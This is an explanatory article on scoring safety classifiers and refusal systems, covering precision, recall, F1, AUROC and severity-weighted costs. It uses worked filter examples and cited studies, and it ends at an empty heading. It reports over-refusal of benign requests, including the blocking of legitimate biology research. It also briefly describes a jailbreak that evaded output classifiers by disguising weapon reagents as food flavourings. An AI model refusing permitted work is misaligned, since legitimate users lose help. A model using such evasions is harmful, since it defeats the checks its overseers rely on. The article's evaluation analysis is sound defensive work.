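# Severity-weighted scoring for safety classifiers and refusal systems

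## What safety classifiers do and how their errors are counted

Severity-weighted scoring measures how well a safety filter works. An evaluator multiplies each of the filter's mistakes by a number that stands for the harm it does, then adds up the results, rather than simply counting the mistakes. The filter may be a safety classifier, a model that labels requests, responses or other content as harmful or harmless so that the rest of the system can block it, send it for review or let it pass. Or it may be a refusal system, a broader term for whatever makes an AI model decline a request, whether its own training or a separate classifier. Both can make two kinds of mistake. A miss lets harmful material through, and a false block stops harmless material.

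People who build and test these systems disagree about how to judge a system by its two kinds of mistake. Common practice is to count errors and report ratios, chiefly precision and recall. Critics of this practice want to weight errors by severity, meaning how bad the harm is if it happens. Others would rather not add unlike harms together, and set a separate requirement for each level of severity. All three approaches use the same basic counts, which are less straightforward than they look.

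### The filters and what a flag sets off

On a social media platform, the classifier is a content filter that scores posts, comments and images. Companies can buy a ready-made filter such as Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, which rates text and images for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. When a filter flags a post, the platform can remove it, queue it for human review, or report it to an outside body, as US law requires for apparent child sexual abuse material.

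AI developers use input classifiers to check users' prompts and output classifiers to check the model's answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got past Anthropic's version of this pair, which was meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The attackers told the model to refer to reagents as food flavourings, so an output classifier that saw only the answer could not easily tell it was harmful. Anthropic's researchers addressed this with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the prompt. To save money, they also tried running a cheap classifier on all traffic and an expensive one only on the roughly 10% that the cheap one flagged. A flag at the first stage leads to a second check rather than a refusal, so the cheap classifier can flag many harmless requests without causing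 them to be refused. Its false-positive rate can therefore be far higher than the rate at which the system refuses harmless requests.

Jailbreak detectors do a different job from content filters, although people often group the two together. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The detector has to recognize the technique, even in a prompt with no openly harmful words. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that one production guard model caught 97.4% of plainly harmful prompts but only 28.9% of jailbreaks.

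Misuse monitors work on a longer timescale. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a page for companies that build on its models, OpenAI looks for suspicious activity across a customer's traffic and suspends access when the signals pass set thresholds. If the customer has given each of its own users an identifier, OpenAI can suspend only the user involved, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, the whole organisation may lose access. The suspension lasts seven days, but customers can appeal to regain access sooner. Because these monitors judge accounts, error counts per request do not apply to them.

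Finally, the model itself can refuse requests because of its training, without a separate classifier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of these refusals with the outer safeguards switched off. The tests measure whether the model responds safely to harmful requests and whether it refuses legitimate ones. The second error is over-refusal, which Anthropic defines as refusing to respond to benign prompts. OpenAI built its main test set from conversations that its existing models had not handled well, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists model refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection as parts of one defence, and says the checks may slow, pause or stop users' legitimate work.

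A safety system can also take a middle course between blocking and allowing a request. When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model with strong abilities in biology and cybersecurity, the system usually passes the request to a weaker Opus model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the user sees a notice of the switch, and that the conversation pauses instead if the user has turned off automatic switching. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user didn't type can trigger them. Anthropic at first did not tell users about downgrades for requests about building frontier AI models, but it made them visible in June 2026 after researchers complained (Fortune, 2026).

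The harm from a false block can range from a somewhat weaker answer to a week without access. The standard measures count every false block as one error.

### Four outcomes and three ratios

Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical commercial filter as computing a risk score S(y) for a text y, letting the text through if S(y) is at or below the threshold τ, and returning nothing otherwise. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but blocks more harmless material, and raising it does the reverse.

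In an invented example, a service receives 1,000,000 requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and its operator is choosing between two filters. Under each filter, every request has one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful and blocked (true positive) | 920 | 700 |
| Harmful and let through (false negative, or miss) | 80 | 300 |
| Harmless and blocked (false positive, or false block) | 5,000 | 5,000 |
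| Harmless and let through (true negative) | 994,000 | 994,000 |

Three ratios summarise the table.

- **Recall** is the share of harmful items that the filter blocks. For Filter A it is 920 / 1,000, or 92%. For Filter B it is 700 / 1,000, or 70%.
- **Precision** is the share of blocked items that are harmful. For Filter A it is 920 / 5,920, about 15.5%. For Filter B it is 700 / 5,700, about 12.3%.
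- **The false-positive rate** is the share of harmless items that the filter blocks. For both filters it is 5,000 / 999,000, about 0.5%.

Much of the confusion comes from the ratios having different denominators. Filter A allows 199 out of every 200 harmless requests, but more than five out of six of the requests it blocks are harmless.

These calculations require a definition of "harmful", which is a policy decision. Anthropic, writing about Fable 5.1, defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block, so the developer's intention determines what counts as an error. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks professional research on viruses and toxins because the same work can help make a weapon or a medicine. Makers of live vaccines, for instance, have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against.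 Turning away a vaccine researcher therefore counts as a correct block under the policy, even though answering would have caused no harm. A policy that allowed the request would move it from the first row of the table to the third and change every ratio.

The false-positive rate also depends on whose requests go through the filter. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, describe the usual way to set a threshold. The operator chooses a false-positive budget, say 5%, runs the detector on a collection of harmless prompts, and sets the threshold at the score that only 5% of them exceed. The researchers did this with 200 curated instructions, then applied the same threshold to harmless prompts from real chatbot users. One jailbreak detector, MTK, had a false-positive rate between 11.6% and 27.2% on these prompts, depending on which of four language models it was guarding.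 The rate was higher because real users write stranger prompts than dataset authors do.

At Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues instead set their thresholds on real conversations. They aimed to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges, and their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. That figure is a flag rate, the share of all traffic that is flagged, rightly or wrongly. A developer can measure it without knowing which flags were correct. When harm is rare, it is slightly higher than the false-positive rate (0.59% against 0.50% for Filter A), so it is a decent substitute. By this measure Filters A and B flag rather too readily, though Anthropic's system covers only one narrow group of weapons and a general filter must cover far more topics.

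### Why precision is low when harm is rare

Filter A has a recall of 92% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, but most of its blocks are wrong because the base rate, the share of all items that are harmful before any filtering, is 0.1%. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so the filter blocks more harmless requests than harmful ones even though it blocks only a small fraction of the harmless requests.

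If π is the base rate, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

For Filter A, πR is 0.00092 and (1 − π)F is 0.005, which again gives a precision of 15.5%. Better recall would hardly help, since catching all 1,000 harmful requests with the same 5,000 false blocks would raise precision only to 16.7%. For half its blocks to be correct, Filter A would need to cut its false-positive rate from 0.5% to about 0.09%.

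On a test set that is half harmful and half harmless, Filter A's recall and false-positive rate stay the same, but its precision is 99.5%. Filter B's precision is 99.3%, so both filters would look nearly flawless.

Published evaluations tend to use test sets with a high share of attacks. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked agents. A hijacked agent is an AI system that acts through software tools and that an outsider has redirected with planted instructions. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the eleven evaluations varied the share. The researchers then tested their own detectors at lower attack rates. One caught 77.1% of attacks and flagged 19.2% of harmless sessions. Those rates would give a precision of about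 80% if half the sessions were attacks. At a 2% attack rate, precision was 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one, and at 0.1% it was 0.4%.

That detector's AUROC was 0.879 throughout. AUROC, a popular summary score, is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. Because it compares one attack with one harmless item, it doesn't depend on how many there are of each.

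Precision also depends on the kind of harmless traffic. At the same 2% attack rate, the detector's precision was 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when they were all hard cases that resembled attacks. A prospective user can learn very little from a precision figure reported with neither the base rate nor a description of the harmless traffic.

### Severity is not confidence

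The four outcomes don't distinguish harmful requests by severity. To do that, an evaluator needs a measure of severity, but a classifier's score usually expresses confidence, or how likely the item is to be harmful at all. Severity and confidence are easy to confuse because both are reported as scores, often on the same scale and with the same labels.

Google's *Safety and content filters*, the documentation for its Gemini models, describes separate probability and severity scores for each type of harm in a response. Both scores run from 0 to 1 and translate into the levels negligible, low, medium and high. In one sample output, a response has a probability of 0.95 of being dangerous content and a severity of 0.43, so the filter rates it as very likely to be harmful but only moderately severe. Google notes that content can also have a low probability and a high severity.

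Google's API blocks content by default if either the probability score or the severity score reaches the chosen level. Its web console uses only the probability score, and users can't change this. The API can therefore block an item with low probability and high severity that the console allows, at what looks like the same setting.

Microsoft's scale runs from 0 to 7 and rates only how serious the consequences of showing the content would be, not how confident the classifier is. In the violence category, a remark that some people need to be slapped is an example of level 3, and direct instructions for killing a stranger are at level 5.

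A filter that relies only on confidence scores may perform worst on the most dangerous requests. Crude abuse is easy to recognise, but people with dangerous aims have a reason to disguise them. Anthropic warns in its account of its biology filters that sophisticated actors make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Such a request could receive a middling confidence score and fall below the threshold for blocking. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it therefore blocked almost all biology queries, including many that were very likely harmless, on the grounds that misuse could be catastrophic. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier and cut those blocks by about 85% in its own tests.

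### The same two filters, by severity

Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests in the example are minor, 90 are serious and 10 are extreme. The totals for the two filters break down as follows.

| Severity | Harmful requests | Filter A catches | Filter B catches | Filter A misses | Filter B misses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Minor | 900 | 860 | 610 | 40 | 290 |
| Serious | 90 | 58 | 81 | 32 | 9 |
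| Extreme | 10 | 2 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| All | 1,000 | 920 | 700 | 80 | 300 |

These are true counts by stipulation. In a real test, ten extreme cases would be too few to trust.

Filter A has higher overall recall and precision than Filter B, but its 92% recall comes almost entirely from minor harms, which make up nine tenths of the total. It catches only 2 of the 10 extreme requests, while Filter B catches 9. An operator who switched from Filter A to Filter B would catch 250 fewer minor requests but 23 additional serious ones and 7 additional extreme ones, with the same number of false blocks.

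## The case for precision and recall

Defenders of plain error counts can accept that an extreme miss is worse than a minor one. They argue that the evaluator should only measure, reporting how much harm the filter misses and how many harmless requests it blocks. Whoever runs the filter should then decide how much those mistakes matter and set the threshold accordingly. A hospital and a school could reasonably decide differently, and building weights into the score would impose the evaluator's view on both.

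### Numbers that outsiders can check

An outsider can recompute precision and recall with only the test items, a harmful-or-harmless label for each, and the filter's decisions. The figures are simple enough for regulators to require, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires them from online platforms.

In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a medical benchmark from 1,100 harmful queries, on subjects such as covert poisoning and lethal overdoses, and 1,000 harmless questions from US medical licensing exams. They ran four filters on both sets.

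| Filter | Harmful queries blocked (of 1,100) | Recall | Harmless queries blocked (of 1,000) | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard (Meta) | 1,085 | 98.6% | 74 | 7.4% |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | 1,063 | 96.6% | 38 | 3.8% |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 1,044 | 94.9% | 53 | 5.3% |
| OpenAI moderation | 506 | 46.0% | 2 | 0.2% |

The recall column here is calculated from the counts. Li and colleagues print higher percentages for two of the filters, 97.5% for Granite Guardian and 98.5% for ShieldGemma, which the counts don't support. Their appendix also conflicts with the counts. It reports that Llama Guard and ShieldGemma both block over 98% of harmful queries and wrongly block 6.4% and 1.3% of harmless ones, respectively. Those figures make ShieldGemma look like the better filter, but the counts show a trade-off, since Llama Guard catches 41 more harmful queries and blocks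 21 more harmless ones. Readers can't tell which version is right, but they can check the arithmetic and see that something is wrong. They couldn't have done so if Li and colleagues had published only a harm-weighted total for each filter.

Outsiders can easily check precision and recall when they have the raw counts. They could check the arithmetic of a severity-weighted score just as easily if the evaluator published the weights and the counts for each level of severity. The severity labels would be harder to check because they require a finer judgment than "harmful" or "harmless".

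Severity weights also give an interested party a way to favor its own filter that unweighted scores don't. In the invented example of Filters A and B, the maker of Filter A could come out ahead by counting an extreme miss as five minor ones, and the maker of Filter B could do so by counting it as a hundred.

### Too few severe cases

The statistical argument is that severe cases are rare in most test sets, so any score that depends on them is noisy. Suppose a filter catches 9 of the 10 extreme requests in a test set. Its measured recall is 90%, but an exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. A perfect result wouldn't settle much either, because a filter that misses a quarter of extreme requests would still catch all 10 about 6% of the time.

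The usual approximation, based on the central limit theorem, gives an interval of 71% to 109% for the same filter, but recall cannot exceed 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred items and recommends Bayesian or better frequentist intervals.

Weighting makes the noise worse. If an evaluator counts one extreme miss as 1,000 minor ones, one more miss among the ten extreme requests adds more to the total than missing all 900 minor requests. Overall recall is much steadier because it uses every harmful request. Filter A's 920 catches out of 1,000 give a confidence interval of about 90% to 94%.

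This is a good argument against trusting a weighted score from an ordinary test set, but a better test set would largely answer it. Recall within a severity level doesn't depend on how common that level is, so an evaluator can collect far more severe cases than normal traffic contains. Li and colleagues did this, and rated 451 of their 1,100 queries critical. A filter that caught 90% of those would have an interval of about 87% to 93%. Their comparison of filters pools all the levels, though, so it doesn't show how many critical queries each one caught. Even with only ten cases, a difference of 9 catches to 2, like the one between Filters B and A, probably isn't luck, though 9 to 6 easily could be.

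### How evaluators score guard models today

Comparisons of guard models, the safety classifiers that check a language model's inputs and outputs, usually report F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct blocks, FP the number of false blocks, and FN the number of misses. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low.

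*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reported F1 for nine guard models on twelve public data sets. It scored only the choice between safe and unsafe, because the models and data sets divide harm into different categories and a finer comparison would have been unfair. This is a practical argument for unweighted scores, since evaluators who can't agree on the categories of harm will struggle to agree on weights for them.

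Kumar and colleagues compared 22 guardrail set-ups, including commercial filters and general language models prompted to act as moderators. They used "weighted F1", which calculates F1 separately for the harmful and harmless classes, then averages the two in proportion to class size, so the weights don't reflect severity. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) criticises this variant as hard to interpret and not monotonic, meaning that the score doesn't always rise with more correct answers or fall with more errors.

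Kumar and colleagues' most useful decision was to report results on harmless prompts and attacks separately. Microsoft's Azure filter scored a perfect 1.000 on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, but 0.010 on an attack set called SAGE. A filter that never blocked anything would also score perfectly on PHTest. Amazon's Bedrock filter had the opposite problem, scoring 0.994 on advanced jailbreaks but 0.112 on a set of ordinary, harmless ChatGPT prompts. If every prompt in that set is harmless, 0.112 means that Bedrock let through only about 6% of them, and reporting that percentage would have been much clearer.

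Kumar and colleagues left out severity weights, but they still had an interest in the result because they work for Enkrypt AI, one of the companies whose products they tested. They also compiled some of the test data themselves. On their own collection of long jailbreak prompts, Enkrypt's commercial guardrail scored 1.000 and the best rival product scored 0.840. The result may be fair, but the choice of test prompts can favour a product just as the choice of weights can.

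### The weights inside F1

Any single number that combines misses with false blocks has to give each a weight. The simplest such number is the error rate, the share of all items that the filter gets wrong. Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024) point out in *Selecting a classification performance measure* that it treats both kinds of error as equally serious, which they consider wrong for most problems. For example, Filter A makes 5,080 errors in a million requests, while having no filter would produce only 1,000, all of them misses, so the service would have a better error rate with Filter A switched off.

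A miss generally lowers F1 more than a false block does. Each adds one to the denominator, but because the number of harmful items in a test set is fixed, a miss also means one fewer catch. One miss therefore lowers F1 by about as much as (2 − F1)/F1 false blocks do. This is about one false block when F1 is close to 1, three when it is 0.5, and nine when it is 0.2.

In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved that if a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the highest F1 it can reach. To maximise F1, a filter that can reach 0.8 should block anything at least 40% likely to be harmful, and one that can reach only 0.2 should block anything at least 10% likely to be. The weight F1 gives a miss therefore depends on how good the filter is, although the harm to a victim does not. They also showed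 that a classifier that can't tell harmful from harmless at all gets its best expected F1 by flagging everything.

F1 also depends on the base rate. The table below gives F1 for the four medical filters, calculated from the counts above, for the benchmark and for traffic in which 1 query in 1,000 is harmful.

| Filter | F1 on the benchmark | F1 at 1 harmful query in 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Granite Guardian | 0.966 | 0.048 |
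| Llama Guard | 0.961 | 0.026 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.950 | 0.035 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.629 | 0.266 |

OpenAI's filter moves from last place to first, by a wide margin, even though its behaviour hasn't changed. False blocks far outweigh the other terms in the formula at the lower base rate, and OpenAI's filter makes very few of them. A developer who picked a filter by its benchmark F1 would accept a trade-off between misses and false blocks that nobody chose.

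A much less common variant, Fβ, lets the evaluator decide how much recall matters relative to precision. Powers (2015) notes in *What the F-measure doesn't measure* that equal weighting is so widespread that people often take "F-measure" to mean F1.

### Curves that postpone the choice

Another way to avoid choosing weights is to report results at every threshold. A ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate, with one point for each threshold. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall in the same way, but it changes with the base rate because precision does.

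If one filter's ROC curve lies above another's at every point, it is the better filter however an operator weighs misses against false blocks. This holds only if all misses are equally bad, since a filter can have the higher curve and still miss the most extreme requests. The curves also usually cross, and then the choice depends on the threshold again. The statistician David Hand cites an earlier study in which one classifier beat all the others at every point on only one of ten data sets.

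An operator who judges a miss to be k times as bad as a false block should block anything whose probability of being harmful is at least 1/(k + 1), which is 10% when k is 9. This rule works only if the filter's scores are accurate probabilities, and Liu and colleagues found that guard models tend to be overconfident. On jailbreak prompts, the WildGuard model had an F1 of 92.8%, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 34.9 percentage points. Operators of such a model would have to find the right threshold by trial and error on labelled data.

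### Hand's objection to AUROC

When curves cross, evaluators often fall back on AUROC, the area under the ROC curve. They don't have to choose a threshold or weights, and everyone who calculates it from the same data gets the same answer. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, acknowledges these advantages but argues that AUROC contains implicit weights that differ from one classifier to the next.

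His argument starts from the cost of running a filter at threshold t:

loss(t) = cπ(1 − R(t)) + (1 − c)(1 − π)F(t)

The number c, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily the loss counts a miss relative to a false block. At c = 0.5 the two count equally, and at c = 0.9 a miss counts nine times as much. For each value of c, some threshold minimizes the loss. Hand showed that ranking filters by AUROC amounts to ranking them by the average of these minimum losses over a range of values of c. This average equals 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC), where π is the base rate.

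The problem is that how much each value of c counts in that average depends on how the filter's scores are spread. If a filter's scores are accurate probabilities and it gives many requests a 1% chance of being harmful, the average leans towards c = 0.99, where a miss is as bad as 99 false blocks. If another such filter gives many requests a 50% chance, its average leans towards treating the two errors as equally bad. Hand compares this to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then deciding who is taller by comparing the numbers. He argues that how bad a miss is depends on the problem, so it can't change with the filter.

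Hand's alternative, the H-measure, uses the same distribution of c for every classifier. Evaluators who know something about the costs should supply their own distribution. Otherwise, Hand suggests a default of Beta(2,2), with density 6c(1 − c), which gives the most weight to equal costs and less towards the extremes. The H-measure converts the average loss L into a score, H = 1 − L/Lmax, where Lmax is the loss of a classifier that can't tell the classes apart.

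The choice of measure can change which classifier ranks higher. Hand compared two classifiers on a small set of bank customers and found that the second had the higher AUROC (0.591 against 0.567) but the lower H (0.035 against 0.038). Both classifiers were only slightly better than guessing and the gaps are tiny, so the example doesn't show that the measures often disagree in ways that matter.

The default distribution is a poor fit for filters that guard against extreme harm. It puts about 94% of its weight on scenarios where neither error is more than nine times as bad as the other, and only 0.03% on those where a miss is more than 99 times as bad as a false block. Someone testing a filter for bioweapons requests would probably need a different distribution, and choosing one requires the value judgment that AUROC seemed to make unnecessary.

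Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, defend AUROC against Hand's criticism, which they note doesn't apply to its basic use as a measure of ranking. They reject his assumption that operators always find the best threshold. If the operator instead picks an item at random and uses its score as the threshold, AUROC corresponds to an average loss over a distribution of costs that is the same for every classifier. They also consider the H-measure's Beta(2,2) distribution no less arbitrary than treating all values of c as equally likely.

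Operators do miss the best threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues, for instance, found that thresholds meant to allow 5% false positives produced as many as 27% on real users' prompts. But operators don't choose thresholds at random either. An AI developer that will tolerate false blocks on only one request in a thousand cares about performance at the left edge of the ROC curve, while AUROC mostly measures performance on the rest of it.

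### Reporting the two rates separately

A simpler reply to Hand is to stop averaging. An evaluator can fix the false-positive rate at a level the operator would accept and report recall at that rate. Hand and colleagues list this as one of the options for cases where the base rate is unknown. It makes the value judgment explicit, as a limit on false blocks.

With two separate rates, users can choose between classifiers even when neither is better on both. Compared with OpenAI's filter, Llama Guard catches 52.6 percentage points more of the harmful medical queries and blocks 7.2 points more of the harmless ones. If 1 query in 1,000 is harmful, Llama Guard is the better choice for anyone who thinks a miss is worse than about 137 false blocks. If 1 in 100 is harmful, that threshold falls to about 14. Users couldn't make this calculation from a published F1 or AUROC alone.

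The calculation assumes that every miss does the same harm and every catch prevents that harm. Li and colleagues also tested filters in front of language models, with another model judging the answers, and found that this assumption can be far from true. Without a filter, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to only 1.6% of the harmful queries, because it refused or safely redirected nearly all of them. Llama Guard cut that to 0.1%, so its 1,085 catches prevented fewer than 20 unsafe answers. In front of Mistral-7B-Instruct, which gave unsafe answers to 38.9% of the queries, the same filter with the same recall prevented more than 400.

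## The case for weighting errors by harm

Supporters of harm weighting argue that operators run filters to reduce harm, so an evaluator should score a filter by the harm it lets through and the harm it causes by obstructing legitimate use. Error counts are a poor substitute for this measure. The Trust & Safety Professional Association's guidance, *implementing safety by design*, notes that the most prevalent types of abuse, such as spam, are not the most severe, and that the most severe harms are generally rarer. A filter's overall recall therefore mostly reflects how well it catches less severe abuse.

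### When to block a single request

The method comes from decision theory. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), the computer scientist Charles Elkan starts from the rule that a classifier should choose whichever option has the lowest expected cost. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, C_miss the cost of letting a harmful request through and C_block the cost of blocking a harmless one. Correct decisions cost nothing. Allowing the request then costs p × C_miss on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p) × C_block, so the filter should block when

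p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_block

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p* = C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

The 1/(k + 1) rule from the previous section is this formula with C_block set to 1 and C_miss to k.

| Cost of a false block | Cost of a miss | Threshold p* | Harmless requests worth blocking to stop one harmful one |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | about 0.09 | 10 |
| 1 | 1,000 | about 0.001 | 1,000 |

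An operator in the second or third row will block many requests that are probably harmless. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. The operator therefore doesn't have to put a dollar value on a harm, only decide how many false blocks are as bad as one miss.

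The same reasoning covers requests that differ in severity. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false block, 1 for a minor miss and 1,000 for an extreme miss. A request with a 30% chance of minor harm has an average penalty of 0.3 if the filter allows it and 0.7 if the filter blocks it, so the filter should allow it. A request with a 1% chance of extreme harm has an average penalty of 10 if allowed and 0.99 if blocked, so the filter should block it. No single confidence threshold can produce both decisions, because any threshold low enough to block the second request also blocks the first.

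This rule needs accurate probabilities, which are hard to get at a threshold of one in a thousand. Finding the threshold by trial and error instead would take a very large set of labelled requests. With either method, the filter would block a great many harmless requests, which is the main worry about overblocking.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. A well-known data set on German bank loans came with a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for turning away a good customer and 0 for either correct decision. But a bank that refuses a loan has the same money afterwards whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both refusals must have the same cost. The lost profit of 1 should instead be entered as a gain from lending to good customers. The equivalent mistake in scoring a filter is to subtract the harm done by each miss and also add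 the harm prevented by each catch. This counts the same harm twice, which doubles the weight of a miss relative to a false block.

### Adding up the harm that gets through

To score a whole filter, an evaluator gives each severity level s a weight w_s. If the test set has n_s harmful requests at that level and the filter misses m_s of them, then

total harm missed = Σ w_s m_s

severity-weighted recall = 1 − (Σ w_s m_s) / (Σ w_s n_s)

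Severity-weighted recall is the share of the harm that the filter stops, and it equals ordinary recall when every weight is 1.

Filter A, from the earlier example, missed 40 minor, 32 serious and 8 extreme requests. Filter B missed 290 minor, 9 serious and 1 extreme request. The next table shows their scores under three sets of weights.

| Weights (minor, serious, extreme) | Harm missed by A | Harm missed by B | Weighted recall of A | Weighted recall of B |
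|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1, 1, 1 | 80 | 300 | 92.0% | 70.0% |
| 1, 2, 5 | 144 | 313 | 87.3% | 72.3% |
| 1, 10, 1,000 | 8,360 | 1,380 | 29.2% | 88.3% |

Filter A wins under the mild weights and loses badly under the steep ones. The point where the ranking changes is easy to find. Count a minor miss as 1, a serious one as s and an extreme one as e. Filter A then misses 40 + 32s + 8e, and Filter B misses 290 + 9s + e. Filter B has the lower total when

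23s + 7e > 250

Switching to Filter B would catch 23 more serious and 7 more extreme requests, but 250 fewer minor ones. If an extreme harm is at least as bad as a serious one, and a serious one at least as bad as a minor one, Filter B is the better choice whenever a serious miss counts for more than about 8.3 minor ones, whatever the weight on extreme harm. It is also the better choice whenever an extreme miss counts for more than about 32.4 minor ones, whatever the weight on serious harm. Someone who thinks an extreme harm is as bad as 50 minor ones would therefore choose Filter B, and so would someone who thinks it is as bad as a million.

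Both filters make 5,000 false blocks, which doesn't affect the choice between them but does affect whether to run a filter at all. With weights of 1, 10 and 1,000, an unfiltered service would let through 11,800 units of harm. If a false block counts as much as a minor miss, Filter A's total is 13,360 and Filter B's is 6,380, so Filter A would do more harm than good despite its 92% recall.

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) used this kind of score to compare AI systems that give medical advice. They built 100 cases from questions that doctors had sent to specialists, and listed 4,249 possible actions. Three physicians rated each action on a scale from 1, meaning that taking it would do severe harm, to 9, meaning that leaving it out would. The researchers calculated precision, recall and F1 with mild, moderate and severe errors weighted 1, 8 and 24. These weights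 would also favour Filter B, since 23 × 8 + 7 × 24 is 352.

Wu and colleagues searched a grid of possible weights for a region where small changes barely altered the ranking of the models, then chose the lowest weights that met their standard. This is a sensible defence against the objection that slightly different weights would have changed the winner. But a ranking can be stable around the wrong weights, so its stability doesn't show that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

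Their benchmark also shows that doing nothing can be harmful. Making no recommendation had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the AI systems, and more than 80% of the systems' severe errors were omissions. False blocks, like misses, can vary in severity, but a fixed C_block of 1 treats them all as equally severe.

### Scoring over a range of weights

Medical statisticians have a similar problem with screening tests. A missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary biopsy, but patients and doctors disagree about how much worse. In *Decision curve analysis* (2006), Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed inferring the weight from the level of risk at which a patient would choose treatment. A man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20% is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because a 20%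 risk is odds of 1 to 4. This reverses Elkan's formula by deriving the weights from the threshold.

The threshold then fixes the value of a test, which they call its net benefit:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p*/(1 − p*)

Here n is the number of patients, TP the number of true positives and FP the number of false positives. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare the last factor to an exchange rate, since it converts false positives into the same unit as cancers found. A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding 7 cancers per 100 patients with no unnecessary biopsies.

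At a threshold of 10%, where a miss is nine times as bad as a false block, Filter A's net benefit is 364 catches per million requests and Filter B's is 144, compared with zero for blocking nothing and minus 110,000 for blocking everything. Each filter's net benefit falls to zero when the threshold equals its precision, which is 15.5% for Filter A and 12.3% for Filter B. An operator with a threshold of 20% would therefore do better using neither filter.

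Filter A has a higher net benefit than Filter B at every threshold, because it catches more requests with the same number of false blocks. Net benefit weights false alarms relative to misses, but it counts every catch equally. To account for severity, an evaluator has to replace the number of true positives with the harm prevented. With severity weights of 1, 10 and 1,000, Filter A prevents 3,440 units of harm and Filter B prevents 10,420, so Filter B ranks higher.

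The curve is the more useful idea for filters. Analysts calculate net benefit at many thresholds and look for a test that is best across the range reasonable people might choose. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, did this for 740 men whose blood tests had led doctors to recommend a prostate biopsy. About a quarter of them had cancer. The researchers suggested that plausible thresholds run from 10% to 40%, since few men would require a 50% risk of cancer before having a biopsy. That threshold would treat an unnecessary biopsy as being as bad as a missed cancer. Throughout the 10% to 40% range, a statistical model did better than a biopsy for everyone or for no one, so people could choose the model without agreeing on the exact weight.

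When no option is best across the whole range, an evaluator can average over it. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show why the average should cover only the plausible range. Guidelines on tamoxifen, a drug that helps prevent breast cancer, recommend treatment above a risk threshold of between 1.66% and 3%. These thresholds imply that a missed cancer is as bad as 32 to 59 unnecessary treatments. The researchers compared four models that predict the risk, one of which they had tuned to a 2% threshold. By ordinary log loss, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities, the tuned model was the worst, at 0.193 against about 0.156 for the others. Log loss is in effect an average over every possible weighting of the two errors, including many that no doctor would accept. When the researchers restricted the average to the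 range in the guidelines, the tuned model was the best, at 0.0123 against 0.0153.

The plausible range for a safety filter may be far wider. Doctors can differ by a factor of two over tamoxifen, but people disagree much more about how to weigh help with a biological weapon against an insult. An average over such a wide range could again depend mostly on how the evaluator distributes weight within it.

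### Weights by category, by item and by exposure

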